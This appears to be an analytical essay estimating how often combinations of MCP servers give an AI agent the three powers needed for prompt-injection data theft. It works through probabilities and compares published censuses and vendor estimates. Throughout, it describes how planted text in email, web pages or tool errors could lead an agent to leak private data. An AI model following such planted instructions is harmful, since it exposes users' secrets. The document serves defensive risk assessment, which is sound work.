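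Email servers are a good reason to think that many servers can take in text from strangers, read private data and send data out. Incoming mail is both a stranger's text and private data, so a server that can read and send mail has all three powers. One server in the trials, ms-365, can open a message, list older ones and send new ones from a Microsoft account. The sample has 54 servers for communication and email. Not all of them can both read and send mail, but it would be surprising if only one or two could.

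Command servers with an open shell also have all three powers. The researchers put 71 of the 1,360 servers (5.2%) in a category for command execution. From the tool descriptions, the models identified 16 tools with all three powers, all of them command tools, and two of these remained after the test runs.

The census can understate what a shell can do. All 18 of Desktop Commander's confirmed tools are listed under reading private data, but its process tools amount to an open shell, so they can also fetch web pages and upload files. A test that checks one expected use of each tool would miss these other uses.

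The share of single servers with all three powers is therefore probably much closer to the 6.8% from descriptions than to 0.1%. We can't be more exact, because the category of 71 command servers doesn't distinguish an open shell from a tool with a short list of permitted commands.

### Ten servers picked at random

The three powers matter just as much when they come from different servers. The paper doesn't estimate how often a random selection of servers would cover all three, but its counts make such an estimate possible.

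Of the 1,360 servers, 128 have a confirmed tool for taking in outside text, and the other 1,232 don't. The chance that none of ten randomly chosen servers has such a tool is (1,232 / 1,360)¹⁰, or 37.2%.

The same method works for pairs of powers, once we allow for overlaps. Four servers have both outside text and private data, so 128 + 155 − 4 = 279 have at least one of the two, and 1,081 have neither. Four servers have both outside text and sending, and five have both private data and sending. Each overlap includes the two servers with all three powers.

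| What all ten servers lack | Servers that lack it | Chance for ten servers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | 1,232 | 37.2% |
| Private data | 1,205 | 29.8% |
| Sending | 1,264 | 48.1% |
| Outside text and private data | 1,081 | 10.1% |
| Outside text and sending | 1,140 | 17.1% |
| Private data and sending | 1,114 | 13.6% |
| All three | 992 | 4.3% |

Adding up the first three chances counts some selections more than once, because a selection can lack two powers at the same time. We correct for this by adding back the chances for pairs and then subtracting the chance for all three:

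100% − (37.2% + 29.8% + 48.1%) + (10.1% + 17.1% + 13.6%) − 4.3% = 21.4%

This calculation treats each pick as independent, so the same server could be picked twice. Excluding repeats changes the answer by much less than a percentage point. The paper's overlap counts add up to 368 servers instead of 370, but that discrepancy also changes the answer by much less than a percentage point.

The result depends far more on which counts go into it. Here is the same calculation for selections of different sizes, using both sets of counts:

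| Servers installed | Confirmed powers | Powers in descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 3 | 1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4% | 69% |
| 10 | 21% | 95% |

The true figure lies between 21% and 95%. The lower figure would be correct only if every unconfirmed tool lacked the power, which can't be right when so many went untested. The higher one depends on every description the models marked being accurate.

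The true figure is probably well above 21%. Ten random servers would include at least one of the 71 command servers about 42% of the time. If most of those 71 offer a free shell, the combination is about twice as common as the confirmed counts suggest.

The other adjustment is to count more tools as able to send data. Zhao and colleagues count a tool if it can send or publish arbitrary text. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can pass information on, because the request itself can carry it. By that standard, the official Fetch server, which accepts any web address, can send data as well as receive it. Not every tool that takes in outside text can do this, since many can query only one fixed service. If they all could, sending data out would require only a tool that takes in outside text and one that reads private data, and ten random servers would together include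 both 43% of the time.

### Why real users' choices differ

People choose servers for what they want to do, so their servers tend to complement one another. Someone with a server for reading files gains little from a second one, but may well want web search and email. A random draw would often pick three servers that read private data and none that sends anything. We therefore expect a real user's ten servers to have all three powers more often than ten servers picked at random.

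Popular servers also seem to take in outside text more often than average. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 177 tools on 20 widely deployed servers for web retrieval, browser control, online collaboration and cloud services. They confirmed that a stranger's text could reach the model in a harmful way through 95 of the tools (54%). In Zhao and colleagues' census, models classified 2,652 of 12,230 tools (22%) as taking in outside text. Popularity explains only part of the difference, because the two studies used different definitions and a team looking for prompt injection has good reason to choose servers that read outside content.

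General-purpose servers made up 45.4% of downloads in AISI's data, a much larger share than they had of listings. These servers are more likely to give an agent several powers at once.

The calculation above doesn't apply to a coding agent whose host has a built-in shell, because that agent has all three powers before the user installs any server.

A user can reduce the risk by choosing servers that exchange data only with one company, such as ten servers for that company's own products. Avoiding certain categories of server wouldn't help much, because 90.5% of the categories in the revised census include all three powers somewhere among their servers. Social media servers are the most likely to take in outside text, development and testing servers to read private data, and communication servers to send data out. Only the maps and transport category and the multimedia category have no confirmed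 tool for sending data out.

A better estimate would use the servers that people really install together, which the configuration files that Tounoussi and colleagues collected might show.

### What the three powers leave out

The census covers only the theft of private data. Zhao and colleagues also discuss two other harms, in which a stranger's text leads the agent to run a command or write a file. Either could do lasting damage without sending anything out, since a changed settings file can affect what the computer does later. They leave both for future work and don't count how many servers allow them. A tool that can only overwrite files has none of the three powers in their scheme, however much of the disk it can reach.

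Private data can also reach the model through tools that aren't meant to read it. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, traced secrets and personal details through the code of 10,655 servers. In 1,317 of them (12.4%), they found a path from such data to a place where it could leak. For example, a tool may fail and return an error message that contains the user's access key. The host passes this message to the model like any other result, so the key enters the conversation.

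This is a flaw rather than a power, and the 12.4% overestimates how often it supplies the private data in a combination. The figure includes servers that only write a secret to a log on the user's own machine, where the model may never see it. Yan and colleagues also count access keys in outgoing web requests, but sending a service its own key is the normal way to log in to it. Still, a server that looks harmless in the census could expose the kind of data a thief wants.

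### Pynt's estimates

The best-known figures on combinations come from Pynt (2025), a company that sells security for software interfaces. Its researchers used public documentation and open-source agent frameworks to judge whether each of 281 popular MCP set-ups had a sensitive power and whether it processed input from an untrusted source. They found a sensitive power in 72%, untrusted input in 13%, and both in 9%, which they call high-risk.

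Pynt's 9% isn't comparable with Zhao and colleagues' 0.1% or 6.8%. Pynt counts a server as high-risk if it has just two traits, and one of them, a sensitive power, can be anything from basic file operations to using a cloud application. A server that reads web pages and saves them to a folder might qualify, even if it has no private data to read and no way to send anything out.

The two shares for outside text are the closest in meaning. Pynt's 13% is near the 9.4% that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and far below the 44.3% that their models marked from descriptions. Pynt doesn't explain in its summary how it decided that a source was untrusted, so the similarity to the 9.4% may be a coincidence.

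Having both traits makes an attack possible, but the model still has to follow the planted instruction, and the host may ask the user first. Pynt therefore overstates the risk when it describes the 9% as "fully exploitable with no human approval". Pynt itself recommends turning on approval for every server call. Approval isn't a dependable barrier, though. Zhao and colleagues cite figures showing that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let the agent run without asking.

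Pynt also estimated how the risk grows as users add servers. The estimates are on the page for Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* and in the company's summaries, but Pynt has not published the formula, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. We compared Pynt's estimates with what random selections from its own sample would give:

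| Servers | Pynt's estimate | Random selection from Pynt's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% |

Pynt's figure for two servers is too high to come from randomly chosen pairs. A risky pair must include at least one server that takes untrusted input. Since 13% of servers do, only 24% of random pairs would include one.

Pynt may have weighted the servers by how often people combine them, which would be sensible, or it may have used a flat risk per server. A flat risk of 22% would give 53%, 71% and 92% for three, five and ten servers, almost exactly Pynt's numbers, but 22% is more than twice the 9% that Pynt reports for one server. Without the formula, we would rely only on the figures for single servers.

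PolicyLayer similarly estimates that a set of five servers has a 94% chance of including at least one tool that destroys data or executes commands. It found such tools on 43% of servers, and five independent picks give 1 − 0.57⁵, or 94%. The estimate shows how quickly the chance of having a dangerous tool rises as servers are added, but five servers that can each delete something may still have no way to read a private file or send it to anyone.
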